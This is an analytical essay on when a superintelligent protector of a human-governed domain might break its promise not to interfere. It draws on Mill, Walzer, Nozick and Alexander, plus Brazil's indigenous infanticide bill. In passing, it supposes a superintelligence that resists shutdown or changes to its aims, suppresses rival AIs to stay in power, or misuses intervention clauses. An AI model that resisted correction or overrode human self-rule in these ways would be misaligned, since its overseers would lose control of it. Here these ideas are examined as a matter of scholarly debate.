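# When may a superintelligence break its promise not to interfere in a human-governed domain?

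## The promise and the three cases that test it

Several proposals for living alongside superintelligent AI would set aside a place that humans continue to govern. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task that matters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field of interest. A *protected domain* is such a place, a territory or society that humans govern while a superintelligence, its *guarantor*, protects it. The guarantor promises to protect the domain and also gives a *non-interference guarantee*, a promise to leave the domain's internal affairs alone.

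*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short forum proposal, is a plain example of such a domain. It would reserve the Earth or the whole Solar System for humans forever. It argues that people who expect something stranger than themselves to replace them cannot think calmly about what the rest of the universe should contain, and that a guaranteed refuge would help them do so. The refuge would take up at most one star system out of perhaps a septillion. A reader replied that under any scheme that gives people a share of the universe to run as they like, a tiny minority could use its share for something that almost everyone else abhors, such as torturing copies of a controversial politician.

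As long as every danger comes from outside, the guarantor can keep both its promise of protection and its promise of non-interference, because it can turn back invaders without interfering within the border. The promises conflict when the danger starts inside. Suppose the domain's government, a laboratory, or a handful of residents is about to do something terrible. The guarantor must either interfere or risk letting people die whom it promised to protect and could probably have saved with little effort.

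The forum essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* offers the most concrete design that bears on this conflict (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It is named after the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The essay would give a superintelligence that job among countries. The system would stop invasions, genocides, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of comparably powerful AIs that are not aligned to it, but would leave one-off murders to the ordinary police. One reader compared the idea to the United States trying to be the world's policeman while promising to respect other nations' sovereignty, unless they endanger others or violate basic human rights. Nearly everything contentious about a non-interference guarantee concerns exceptions like these.

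### Three assumptions about the guarantor

The guarantor is far stronger than the domain. The night-watchman proposal illustrates this with a Russian invasion of Poland. The superintelligence sees the preparations and tells Russia that the attack will fail. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the superintelligence destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. A human government that stays out of a foreign massacre can argue that intervening would get its soldiers killed, widen the war, or fail. A guarantor this strong can't argue any of these very convincingly. It may still have good reasons to stay out, but they have to be based on the value of the promise or of the self-rule it protects.

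The guarantor is also well-meaning, at least in part. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes a minimal version of this assumption. It tests a "bounded superintelligent authority", a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, against six requirements for governing institutions. The paper assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate and does not simply pursue objectives of its own, since otherwise there is nothing to discuss. Very little goodwill might be enough for human survival. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares it to the concern that humans would presumably feel for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people would not want to let die out if sparing it were safe and took almost no resources. But goodwill of that sort leaves room for serious mistakes, and for values that the residents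 do not share, so a promise is still worth having. Residents would be foolish, though, to rely on a promise from a guarantor that cared nothing for them.

Finally, nobody can compel a superintelligence to keep its promise. It would foresee attempts to shut it down and prepare countermeasures, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) places humans and AI in "a world of statelessness", because no third party can enforce agreements between them. In that analysis, the AI cooperates when humanity can credibly punish misbehaviour, and humanity fares worse as its own position weakens. OpenAI conceded in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans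 in Control*).

This assumption is harsher than the one in Rost's specification, which lets human institutions suspend, replace or dissolve the authority and requires them to reauthorise it periodically. The difference may be smaller than it looks, though, because a superintelligence that accepts correction is, as Rost observes, accepting constraints it could overcome. If an off-switch works only while the machine permits it, people who rely on the switch are relying on the machine to keep another promise.

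*Against Coercion* (2026) gives two reasons why a superintelligence that nobody can punish might keep its word. First, if its existence is legally secure, it has less to gain from a risky and resource-intensive takeover, because it no longer fears that humans will switch it off. Second, where several superintelligences exist, a legal order protects each of them from the others. But a guarantor strong enough to fear neither the domain nor any other AI gets little from such an order. If it has also prevented every rival from coming into existence, the second reason no longer applies, because it has no peers to be protected from. Its promise then rests on its character, meaning whatever its makers managed to build into it.

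That makes the period before the guarantor exists the most important. In the night-watchman proposal, the major powers negotiate a written statement of the system's duties, then check that its developers trained it on that statement and hid nothing else in the system. Once it is running, only a consensus of the major powers, or some similarly demanding procedure, can amend its duties, and the system resists any other attempt to change its aims. It could therefore be very hard to add an exception that nobody thought of at the start, or to remove one that turned out badly.

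No superintelligence exists yet, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, still looks "ahead to superintelligence". Opinions differ on how far off it is. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rost's *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) reports that some 68,000 people had signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The count had passed 133,000 by the time Rost was writing. Rost argues that people can try to prevent unsafe development while also preparing in case prevention fails, and adds that no established literature deals directly with a limited governing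 role for a superintelligence.

The question is what to write into a guarantor before anyone builds one, and what the guarantor ought to do once it exists. Observation cannot settle this yet because none exists, and writers on the subject borrow heavily from older disputes about states, federations and humanitarian war.

### The terms of an exception

An *exception clause* is a term of the guarantee that allows the guarantor to intervene under certain conditions. Its *trigger* is the event or finding that brings the clause into force. For example, a clause might allow the guarantor to intervene if the government kills its own citizens in large numbers. The trigger is then the killing itself, and the guarantor judges whether it has happened. The trigger could instead be a finding, such as a court ruling that mass killing is under way. The decision would then rest with people who may be slow,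 frightened or bribed, rather than with the guarantor.

The night-watchman proposal includes several ways of resolving doubtful cases. A group of humans, perhaps with AI assistance, could interpret the system's duties as courts interpret a statute. The system could also simulate an agreed panel of people and do what the panel would decide, or work out what bargain the world's powers would strike, with each power's influence proportional to its strength. Simulation is quick, and a simulated panel is presumably hard to bribe, but the system would be judging the extent of its own powers.

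Someone also has to watch for the trigger. The same proposal calls for "minimally intrusive surveillance" and describes it as likely to be easy for invasions and somewhat harder for bioterrorism, since an army, unlike a small laboratory, is visible from far away. Residents can therefore lose some privacy because of an exception clause even in the decades when nothing triggers it.

Most arguments about exceptions depend on who is harmed. *Internal harm* is harm whose victims are all inside the protected domain. *Spillover harm* is harm, or a risk of harm, to those outside it. Almost any dangerous activity poses some risk to outsiders, so a drafter who counts every such risk as spillover will classify very few harms as internal.

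Two further devices can partly do the job of an exception clause. One is an *exit right*, the enforceable freedom of a member to leave a community. It is meant to spare the guarantor from judging how a community lives, since anyone who dislikes it can go elsewhere. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes how this could fail after advanced AI. Societies might seal their borders so completely that escape becomes impossible, and in the extreme case rulers might manufacture members who never wish to leave, so the right could still formally exist but never be used. A simpler problem is that if a government refuses to let people leave, someone has to force it to, and if the guarantor does so, that is itself an intervention.

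A *technology ceiling* is a limit on the technology a domain may develop or hold, whether its people choose the limit or someone imposes it on them. A community that votes to do without gene synthesis is exercising self-government. If the guarantor confiscates its gene synthesisers instead, the community loses some of that self-government, even though it may end up with the same equipment. A ceiling also acts earlier than most exception clauses, because it removes the means of doing harm before anyone has threatened to do any.

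### Ten million people, three cases

The three cases take place in a protected domain of ten million people with a government, courts, police and laboratories. The same guarantor protects other human domains beyond its border and has made them the same promises. Intervening in any of the three cases would break the non-interference guarantee, at least if the guarantee has no exceptions. The cases differ in how staying out would affect the promise of protection.

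In case A, the domain's government starts killing a minority. Suppose that soldiers have closed the border, that no refugees get out and that no fighting spreads, so the harm is entirely internal. The case exposes an ambiguity in the promise of protection, which could cover either the domain as a political body or the people who live there. If the guarantor promised to protect the political body, it has kept its promise so far, because no outsider has attacked. If it promised to protect the people, it breaks its promise with every killing it allows. The government can accurately cite the agreement's guarantee of non-interference, and the minority can accurately cite its promise of protection.

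In case B, a laboratory starts training a *rival superintelligence*, one that could defeat or evade the guarantor. Nobody has died, and the domain's own law may well permit the work. But if the rival wins, the guarantor may be unable to keep any of its promises. It can no longer protect these ten million people or anybody else, and its promise of non-interference doesn't bind the rival. Under the night-watchman proposal, other superintelligences are the biggest threat to the peacekeeper, which would either prevent the training runs that might produce them or audit the results. It would also keep improving itself so that the level it considers safe for others could rise over time. Yet the guarantor also has a stake in the outcome. If it merely wanted to stay in power, it would have the same motive to stop a harmless competitor as a dangerous one, and the residents might be unable to tell which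 it had stopped.

In case C, a group works on a pathogen that could escape, though its members may be trying to make a vaccine. The guarantor's promise not to interfere in the group's domain is in tension with its promise to protect the neighbours whom an epidemic would reach. It also owes protection to the ten million, who would probably fall ill first. The case is awkward because there is a risk but no event. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an escape is 1 per cent a year. The chance of at least one escape in fifty years is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. A clause that allows intervention only after an outbreak allows it too late, while one that allows it at a 1 per cent risk may well cover a fair amount of ordinary biology. Unlike in case A, the domain's government may be as alarmed as anyone, and may need only a warning from the guarantor.

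### Six positions

The main positions on exceptions range from the least intervention to the most. The order is rough, because a guarantor that polices borders forbids different things from one that polices laboratories, and a drafter could combine the two.

1. The non-interference guarantee has no exceptions, whatever happens inside the domain.
2. The guarantor enforces a few minimal rules between communities, chiefly that they may not attack one another or hold members who want to leave, and it leaves the rest to them.
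3. The guarantor forbids only the construction of a rival superintelligence, like the "gatekeeper" among the physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios for the future, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises.
4. The domain keeps its self-rule on condition that it lives under a technology ceiling, which the guarantor enforces if the residents do not.
5. The guarantor may step in to stop mass atrocities once human institutions have failed to stop them.
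6. The guarantor intervenes whenever the residents' welfare requires it, whether openly, like Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", or so discreetly that many people doubt it exists, like his "protector god".

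## No exceptions: the case for a promise that always holds

A guarantor that makes no exceptions stays out of all three cases. It lets the killing in case A continue and the training run in case B finish, and in case C it shields the neighbours at the border. Few philosophers ask this much restraint even of human states, and there is no well-known defence of it for a superintelligence. The night-watchman proposal, for example, has many exceptions. The best case has to draw on writers about states and minorities who defended most of this restraint but allowed some exceptions, and those exceptions matter about as much as their arguments.

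### Why outsiders should stay out

John Stuart Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), asked whether a free country may help another people overthrow its own rulers, and answered "as a general rule, No." He thought the only useful test of whether a people is ready for free institutions is whether enough of them will face hardship and danger to get them. If they won't, whoever controls the army and the treasury will soon take the new freedom away or keep its institutions in name only. The struggle also helps prepare people for freedom, because they grow attached to what they have fought for, and an outsider who wins the fight for them deprives them of that preparation. Mill conceded that the objection that nobody learns to be free while enslaved would be decisive if intervention really did deliver freedom.

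This is partly a prediction, and the lasting democracies that began under foreign occupation in West Germany and Japan count against it. It also fits case A badly, because Mill was writing about people who lack free institutions and might gain them by struggle, whereas the minority in case A is dying. Mill also would "not go so far as to say never" to exceptions, and he allowed outsiders to defend themselves, to halt a deadlocked civil war, and to stop a foreign power from crushing a revolt.

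Mill also confined the rule to "civilized" nations. He thought "barbarians" had no rights as a nation, partly because they would not reciprocate and partly because independence generally held them back. Almost everyone now rejects this distinction, which served to excuse colonial rule. It is also dangerous for a protected domain, because ten million humans are not a superintelligence's equals and have little to offer it in return. A guarantor that reasoned about them as Mill reasoned about India could decide that their independence was bad for them. An absolute promise therefore needs a basis that holds even when the parties are unequal.

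The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) that foreigners must presume a certain "fit" between a community and its government. Even if a tyranny has no moral claim on its own citizens, who are free to rebel, foreigners must leave it alone. Mueller, in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States* (2006), finds two arguments in this. The first is that foreigners don't understand a country's history and loyalties well enough to judge the fit. The second is based on self-determination, since the political process belongs to the members even when it goes badly. Walzer's example is Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign in 1978 and spent the following months rearming and bargaining for allies, who made them commit to the kind of regime they would build. A foreign rescue in 1978 would have cut that bargaining short and given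 the rescuers a large say in who governed.

The argument from knowledge is weak against a superintelligence, which might understand the domain better than most residents do. The argument from self-determination is much harder to dismiss. Walzer tests it by imagining that Algeria has a repressive religious dictatorship with deep local roots, and that Sweden has a chemical that, added to Algeria's water, would turn everyone there into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. The chemical would hurt nobody, and most readers would prefer the new regime. Walzer is nonetheless "certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical", because Algerians value their own religion and politics, and a foreigner's valuation cannot override theirs. No state has such a chemical, but a superintelligence might have something close to it, such as the ability to persuade nearly anyone of nearly anything.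 If Walzer is right, being competent and gentle does not give a superintelligence permission to interfere.

But Walzer also allows exceptions. Outsiders may help a nation in active revolt against a state that contains it, and may counter another power's intervention in a civil war. They may also act when a government massacres or enslaves its own people, and the 1980 article adds the expulsion of very large numbers. In such cases, outsiders should instead assume that the government does not fit the community, or that no community is left for it to fit. Case A is the kind of case Walzer had in mind.

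In *The liberal archipelago*, Chandran Kukathas (2003) extends the argument from states to smaller groups and makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts this with the better-known view of Will Kymlicka, another theorist of minority cultures. Kymlicka derives toleration from the value of individual autonomy, so a group that denies girls an education loses its claim to toleration. Kukathas puts toleration before autonomy, to protect liberty of conscience and peace, and would leave the group alone.

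That is about as close to absolutism as any of these writers gets, but Kukathas still leaves the state some role, as the Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) points out. Theories of this kind also depend on a right to exit, according to Survey & Range's *The Archipelago*, and the guarantor might have to enforce that right. In any case, a guarantor would be defending an illiberal community's borders, which is more than tolerating it, and Kukathas's argument for leaving people alone doesn't show that anyone owes them protection.

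### What changes when the outsider is a superintelligence

An absolute promise is easier to check than one with exceptions. Residents need only ask whether the guarantor acted inside the border. If the promise has an exception for massacres, they must also ask whether a massacre had begun and how good the evidence was, and much of that evidence would come from the guarantor. Developers would presumably also find it easier to confirm before launch that the system holds back than that it will judge well in an emergency nobody can stage.

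This advantage is limited, because residents may not notice covert action and someone still has to define interference. Mill permitted outsiders to lend a cause "the moral support" of their opinion, and Walzer did not mean to rule out all diplomatic or economic pressure. But a superintelligence's opinion may act more like the Swedish chemical than like a foreign minister's speech. So even an absolute promise needs a list of what counts as interference, and people will dispute the list.

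The other argument is that the stronger party will interpret any exception. Mill's essay, in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*, contains an uncomfortable example from India. Britain had broken the military power of the Indian states and then lent their princes its own troops, promising to defend them against foreign and internal enemies. Its treaty with the kingdom of Oude, in northern India, also obliged the prince to reform his administration and follow British advice. For more than fifty years Britain complained and sometimes threatened, but did not act. Then it set the treaties aside and took over the government. Mill, who had spent a career at the East India Company, called the takeover "a criminally tardy discharge of an imperative duty". Britain had decided for itself when the prince was in breach, and it gained control of his country. The people of Oude may have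 been better off, but they had no way to make Britain act sooner or leave.

The same passage also counts against absolutism. Once British troops protected them from rebellion, the princes lost the main check on their behaviour, and many governed worse. Mill concluded that Britain had become "morally responsible for all evil it allows them to do". A guarantor that defended the domain's government against its own people would be in Britain's position. The absolutist can reply that the guarantor should promise protection only against outsiders and let rulers face their subjects unaided. That will do little for the minority in case A if only the government has an army.

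If the guarantor intervened once, even justifiably, people in every other domain might also start to think it was holding back only until it had a reason to intervene there. Mill noticed a similar suspicion of England among foreigners who distrusted it. They looked for departures from its ordinary conduct and took them as "the real index to the purposes within".

Whether these costs justify letting a massacre run depends on how large they are. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a massacre, *D* the number it would kill, and *s* the share of those deaths that an exception clause would prevent. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the guarantor misuses the clause, and *W* the harm from misuse, measured in equivalent deaths. Counting only these effects, the absolute promise does better when

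*qW* > *psD*.

Suppose that a massacre of 100,000 people happens once in a thousand years and that the exception clause would prevent 90 per cent of the deaths. The clause would then save an average of 90 lives a year. If it is misused once in ten thousand years, each misuse would have to be worse than 900,000 deaths for the absolute promise to be better. A wrongful intervention could be that bad if it ended self-rule for good, but it would be far less harmful if the guarantor disarmed some soldiers for a week, realised its mistake and left.

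The numbers are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. The absolutist has to think that misuse is fairly likely or hard to reverse. The guarantor also can't be too untrustworthy, because one that would twist an exception clause might simply break a plain promise. The absolute version is therefore most useful with a guarantor that can reliably follow a simple rule but not a complicated one. We can readily imagine such a system, but this argument is narrower than a general distrust of the powerful.

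### States, people and those who never agreed

David Luban, one of the critics Walzer was answering, objected that the theory protects states at the expense of people. *Just War and Human Rights* (1980) denies that outsiders owe non-intervention to every state. The argument, as Mueller sets it out, rests on "socially basic" rights, which people need in order to enjoy any other right. They include security against killing and torture, and subsistence, such as food, shelter and clean water. If a government violates these rights, outsiders may intervene by force, provided that the expected good at least equals the expected harm. *The Romance of the Nation State* (1980) adds that Walzer romanticises the nation and glosses over the conflict and repression inside it. On Luban's account, a government may appear to fit its people only because it has repressed them.

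Walzer replies that the theory's real subject is the political community, and that the state matters because "as individuals need a home, so rights require a location." Rights also determine who gets to decide, and they exclude even well-meaning officials from decisions that belong to others. Walzer has a practical worry too, that if rights were enforced globally and politics in that single arena turned brutal, there would be no refuge and no example of anything different. The same worry applies with some force to one guarantor applying one standard to every human domain.

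These are good replies to someone who wants the guarantor to correct ordinary oppression, but they don't help the absolutist in case A, because Walzer and Luban agree about that case. The absolutist would have to hold that a community's right to govern itself outweighs a minority's claim to rescue, even while the community's government is killing that minority. Opposition to a rescue from most residents would not matter, since a bystander cannot refuse help on a victim's behalf. The absolutist's remaining defence is that a rule without exceptions saves more people over many domains and centuries, but nobody has the estimates needed to support this claim.

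Children present a related difficulty, because much of the case for tolerating harsh communities assumes that members have accepted their rules. In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill claims "perfect freedom" only for conduct that affects nobody else's interests. He would also leave the polygamous Mormons of Utah alone, so long as dissatisfied members could leave and those who suffered under the system did not ask outsiders for help. Newborns and adults with severe dementia can neither leave nor ask for help.

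The absolutist can answer that children don't consent to the guarantor's authority either, that every society shapes its children before they can judge it, and that a guarantor that supervised upbringing would end up supervising nearly everything. This seems a good reason not to interfere with unusual schooling or a strict religion. But it doesn't justify standing by when the community kills a child, who will never grow up to enjoy its self-government.

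### Brazil's bill 1057/2007

Brazil has argued over such a case for almost two decades. In 2007 the deputy Henrique Afonso introduced a bill against the killing of infants in some indigenous communities. Supporters call it Muwaji's Law, after a Suruwahá mother who refused to let her disabled daughter die. The Chamber of Deputies sent it to the Senate in 2015.

Nobody has established how common the practice is. BioEdge's *Indigenous infanticide sparks controversy in Brazil* repeats a claim that 20 of the country's 200 ethnic groups kill newborns who are deformed, twins or the children of single mothers, usually by burying them alive. Even if that count is correct, it does not show how many children die. *Religion and politics*, a Brazilian academic article, disputes that the practice is current and indiscriminate, and traces the campaign to evangelical and conservative groups. Another, *An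 Analysis of the Parliamentary Debate Regarding the Indigenous "Infanticide"*, concludes that legislators ignored the lack of data and refused to compromise, which kept the people affected from participating effectively.

The bill is in effect an exception clause. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei da Câmara nº 119, de 2015* (2015) would have the state respect indigenous practices whenever they conform to constitutional rights and human rights treaties. The state would have to combat practices that include infanticide, slavery and torture, but also domestic violence. Public agencies would keep a register of pregnant women by ethnic group or village, and health agencies would pay special attention to those who are single, widowed or expecting twins. Any citizen who knew of a risk would have to report it. If an investigation found that a family or group meant to persist in such a practice,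 the authorities would have to remove the vulnerable person, at least temporarily.

Survival International's *The Muwaji Law* objects that everyone in a tribal community, including expectant fathers, would have to report any pregnant woman in a "situation of risk" or face prosecution. It adds that this vague phrase might cover any community that once practised infanticide. The Senate text is somewhat milder, as it places the duty on all citizens and refers to liability under existing law. But it never properly defines the risk, so the complaint about vagueness still applies.

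The bill's supporters also matter to the argument about who interprets exceptions. Congress's farming caucus, many of whose members oppose indigenous land claims, recommends voting for the bill in FPA's *SF PLC 119/2015* (2019). The Câmara dos Deputados' *PEC aims to inhibit ethnical-cultural infanticide practiced by Indigenous peoples* reports a separate 2008 proposal that went further. It would have made constitutional respect for indigenous customs and social organisation conditional on respect for life, and it counted abortion alongside the killing of newborns. An absolutist could fairly point out that an exception for saving babies had become tied to other political aims.

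But an absolutist must also say that the state should stay away when it knows that a particular baby is about to die. The bill's critics mostly take a different position, objecting to its evidence and its methods. Indigenous people also disagree among themselves. The Senado Federal's record of the bill shows that speakers at a hearing in November 2016 included a Kamayurá man who had survived attempted infanticide and the leader of an indigenous movement "in favour of life". Brazil's National Health Council had recommended rejecting the bill in 2015. The Senate's human rights committee approved it in 2019, and in August 2026 it was still waiting for a rapporteur in the justice committee.

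A superintelligence could probably find out how many infants die, but only by watching the villages more closely than any register of pregnancies would. Some of the bill's provisions need much less watching. One obliges agencies to protect anyone, including members of the community, who refuses to expose a child to such practices. Another lets them move a pregnant woman out of her village if her child is in danger and she agrees. A guarantor that acted only on requests like these would need no register and no general theory of which customs are acceptable. It would still break an absolute promise and do nothing for a newborn whose whole family had agreed to the killing.

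## Minimal rules between communities: Nozick's framework and the Archipelago

A guarantor that acted only when a resident asked for help in leaving would have few duties. The next position bases a whole social order on that guarantee, adding little more than a ban on attacks between communities. Its best-known philosophical source is the last part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). A blog post about a wizard gives the liveliest version, the Archipelago.

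In the first two parts of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick defends a minimal, or night-watchman, state. In Part III he asks whether anyone could find such a state inspiring. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains that Nozick thinks it is impossible to realise every social and political good at once, because people differ somewhat in which world they would most like to live in.

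### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick's argument starts with a thought experiment in which you imagine a world you would like to live in. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) quotes the opening lines, which say that you may leave out people who are now alive and add others you invent. The world then exists, but its rational inhabitants have the same power as you, so each can stay or leave for a world they imagine. You can leave too. Nozick asks whether any world would last as people keep creating and leaving them.

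Nozick calls a world *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. He calls a world that everyone is free to leave an "association". A world that forbids some of its inhabitants to emigrate is an "east-berlin", a reference to the Berlin Wall, which was still standing in 1974.

Stability limits what anyone can get away with. Let *uᵢ(A)* be how well off person *i* is in association *A*. If *A* is stable, it contains no smaller group *S* such that

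*uᵢ(S)* > *uᵢ(A)* for every member *i* of *S*,

because the members of such a group would secede. (Nozick notes the link to what game theorists call the core.) Suppose that ten people each grow ten sacks of grain, and that one of them becomes king and takes five sacks from each of the others. The nine subjects have five sacks each and would have ten without him, so they leave. The king loses his kingdom although no rule forbids exploitation.

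Nozick also reasons by analogy with a competitive market. Communities bid for newcomers who would benefit them, so each person receives roughly what their presence is worth to the others, unless all the members accept some other principle, such as equal shares. He calls the argument intuitive and admits he has not shown that stable worlds exist.

You could cheat by imagining subjects who want nothing more than to be your slaves. Nozick therefore forbids you to imagine people who must, as a matter of logic, most want to live in your world. He also forbids you to give them a history that you know will cause them to want it. He reasons that you can't exploit the effect of an upbringing if you don't know about it. This was a technicality in 1974, but it becomes much more important if a government can ask an AI which upbringing produces contented subjects.

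Even without cheating, a stable world can be vile. Nozick grants that the principle its inhabitants all accept "might be quite atrocious".

### From imagined worlds to real communities

Real people can't create worlds at will, but they can found, join and leave communities. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader applies the definition to communities: a community is a utopia for its members if and only if it is stable, meaning that none of them would rather belong to any other community that they think would last. Members judge only the community's institutions, and by their own standards, so a monastery and a casino town could both qualify.

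Nozick therefore wants politics to provide a *framework* within which many such communities can exist side by side, and he identifies this framework with the minimal state. The communities can be as strict as they like. A commune may refuse to let any member opt out of equal sharing, and a religious town may ban books, because their members have chosen to live there.

Bader discusses two ways in which reality differs from the model. One is that emigrating can mean losing a home, a job and most of one's friends, while imagining a new world takes almost no effort. People may then stay only because they would lose too much by leaving, so their staying no longer shows that they are content. If leaving would be as bad for each of the king's subjects as losing three sacks of grain, he can take nearly three sacks from each of them every time they choose whether to stay, and nobody will leave.

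The other difference is that real communities, unlike imagined worlds, affect each other and can use force. People who stay because someone coerces them are not living in a utopia either. So stability is a sign of utopia only if nobody is coerced and people can move without loss, and no real community meets that standard exactly.

Nozick distinguishes imperialists, who want to force everyone to live in their utopia, from missionaries, who want to convert everyone but only by persuasion. On Bader's reading, Nozick's framework forbids imperialist behaviour but not imperialist communities, so a town whose religion commands it to conquer the world may exist as long as it doesn't act on that command. Bader justifies the ban without relying on any theory of rights, on the grounds that everyone's wishes can in principle be satisfied together as long as they concern their own community and not how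 other people must live.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* suggests a different reason to forbid conquest. Nobody knows which communities suit which people, so sensible utopians would agree to let people try them out, and conquest would spoil the experiment. Nozick compares people who try to design one ideal society to cavemen who sit down to design the best society for all time.

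A superintelligence, though, might predict fairly well how a community would turn out. This weakens the case for experiment, although Nozick insisted that people must try ideas out and not just simulate them on a computer. The argument from human variety holds up better, because even a perfect forecaster would presumably find that different people want different communities.

### Why Bader is not persuaded

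Bader finds three arguments for the minimal state in Part III and thinks all of them fall short. One is that the minimal state is inspiring because utopias can grow inside it. This argument will appeal to people who already want everyone to live as they choose, but it gives nobody else a reason to be inspired. Many states that do more than the minimal state also leave room for utopian communities.

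The argument from common ground is stronger. Any restriction beyond those of a minimal state would rule out somebody's utopia, so the minimal state is the most extensive state compatible with every utopia. Bader accepts this as an upper limit, but it sets no lower limit, and a smaller state or no state at all might be just as compatible. The argument also takes no account of how a community became stable. If a government kills or brainwashes everyone who would rather live elsewhere, the remaining members may all be satisfied, and the community then counts as stable.

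Nozick's remaining argument is that the minimal state is the best means of reaching utopia. Bader replies that this depends on the facts. A larger state might bring people closer to utopia by making it easier to move, or even by forcing someone to stay. If a village would collapse without its only doctor, forcing the doctor to stay gives everyone but the doctor the community they want.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive a guarantor's duties directly from the model. In case A, the government could make its domain stable by finishing the massacre. A ban on killing therefore needs another basis, such as the individual rights Nozick defends earlier in the book. Once a drafter has included one right, it is natural to ask whether to include others.

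The model does support some rules, though. Real communities can attack each other, so the guarantor has to prevent conquest. Nozick, in a passage Bader quotes, likewise has the central authority stop communities from "invading and seizing others, their persons or assets". The guarantor also has to prevent communities from holding members who want to go, since staying proves nothing if members can't leave.

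Children need a separate rule because a community shapes what they want, and Nozick forbade anyone imagining a world to shape what its inhabitants want. But a guarantor that applied his ban literally would have to abolish parenthood, because nearly all parents hope their children will want the life prepared for them. A workable rule must require less, perhaps only that every child learns that other ways of life exist and how to reach them.

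### The Archipelago, rule by rule

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, published on the blog Slate Star Codex on 7 June 2014, fills in the rules that Nozick left vague. It begins with a dispute about which harms a government may act against. Under the *strict* principle of harm, a government may act only against violence and theft, which Alexander describes as "literally breaking your leg or picking your pocket". Under the *loose* principle, it may also act against indirect harms, such as tobacco advertising, enormous sodas or hate speech.

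Alexander thinks hardly anyone is satisfied with the strict principle, because a billboard that leads more people to smoke does real damage without physically touching anyone. But the loose principle revives the endless arguments that liberalism was supposed to settle. One side demands a ban on gay marriage because it believes it will spread disease, and the other demands a ban on religious schools because it believes they will breed hate crimes.

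Alexander's solution is to let people separate. In his story, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony chooses its own principle of harm. The wizard doesn't want to rule, but he helps set up a united government, UniGov, to keep order between the colonies. Like Kukathas, Alexander would leave most of life to the communities, but he gives UniGov more duties as the post goes on.

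UniGov's first task is defense against invaders. Every community contributes to a common military, which has no other job. UniGov can defend a community from outside its border, without knowing how anyone inside lives.

Next, UniGov deals with externalities, which are harms that one community's activities impose on others. If some communities emit so much carbon that global warming threatens to destroy their neighbours, Alexander has UniGov order them to stop and send the military if they refuse. This gives UniGov a say over power stations and factories. It still intervenes only over effects that cross a community's border, although it is hard to decide which effects count as crossing it.

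The rule on unwanted information limits speech between communities. No community may broadcast films that objectify women to one that wants to avoid them, or bring televisions to people who have chosen a primitive life. Each community decides how much contact it has with the others, but in practice its rulers will often make that decision. UniGov may then be helping them keep news from their own subjects.

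To explain the exit rule, Alexander imagines conservative Christians who start a colony and have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy. If anyone blocks her way, threatens her family or coerces her in the slightest, "UniGov burns their city and salts their field." Presumably this is partly a joke, since the fire would also kill other people who wanted to leave. But even with a milder punishment, UniGov would need an office in the colony and would have to know something about what happens to the families of those who leave.

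Alexander doesn't think a right to exit is nearly enough for children. A small child may not know that leaving is possible, or may feel that it would betray the family. So UniGov enforces "pretty strict laws on child-rearing" and sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities and how to ask to leave. Even a colony that bans all foreign films must admit this representative. UniGov therefore has to enter every school and, to enforce the child-rearing laws, many homes.

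Alexander suggests a tax rule for parents who move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then go home once their children have grown up. They would pay higher taxes afterwards. UniGov would have to track them to their next community and judge why they had moved. The tax is less intrusive than teaching children how to leave their parents, but it is even further from keeping the peace. It also makes leaving more expensive, whereas Bader's argument is a reason to make it cheaper. Alexander accepts that it would be objectionable to make the daughter subsidise the colony that oppressed her, and suggests that people like her might pay UniGov instead.

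UniGov's rules therefore bring back the loose principle of harm. A ban on invasion fits the strict principle, and perhaps a ban on ruinous emissions does too. But a film that someone would rather not see causes no physical injury, and neither does an upbringing that leaves a child ignorant of the outside world. Communities that would once have argued over what to ban at home may instead argue over what UniGov should count as contamination or abuse. There would probably be fewer such arguments, which is a gain, but communities would still have reason to seek control of UniGov.

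What appears to be an earlier version of Alexander's post describes the online role-playing game that inspired it. Each community applied to join by stating the level of technology (and magic) it thought best for human flourishing. A superhuman power then held each community at that level and protected it from the others. About two dozen people agreed to play, and their communities included liberal democracies, monastic orders and tribes of violent cannibals. The game shows how much variety people will invent when they don't have to live in the communities they create.

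Alexander has doubts about a real-world Archipelago, because there is no unsettled frontier and people are rooted in their jobs, families and friendships. Americans can move to any of fifty states, with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few do so for political reasons. A rich and capable guarantor could reduce some of the obstacles by supplying land and paying for the journey. It could not so easily move a person's relatives and friends, so a ruler could still exploit people's attachment to those they would leave behind.

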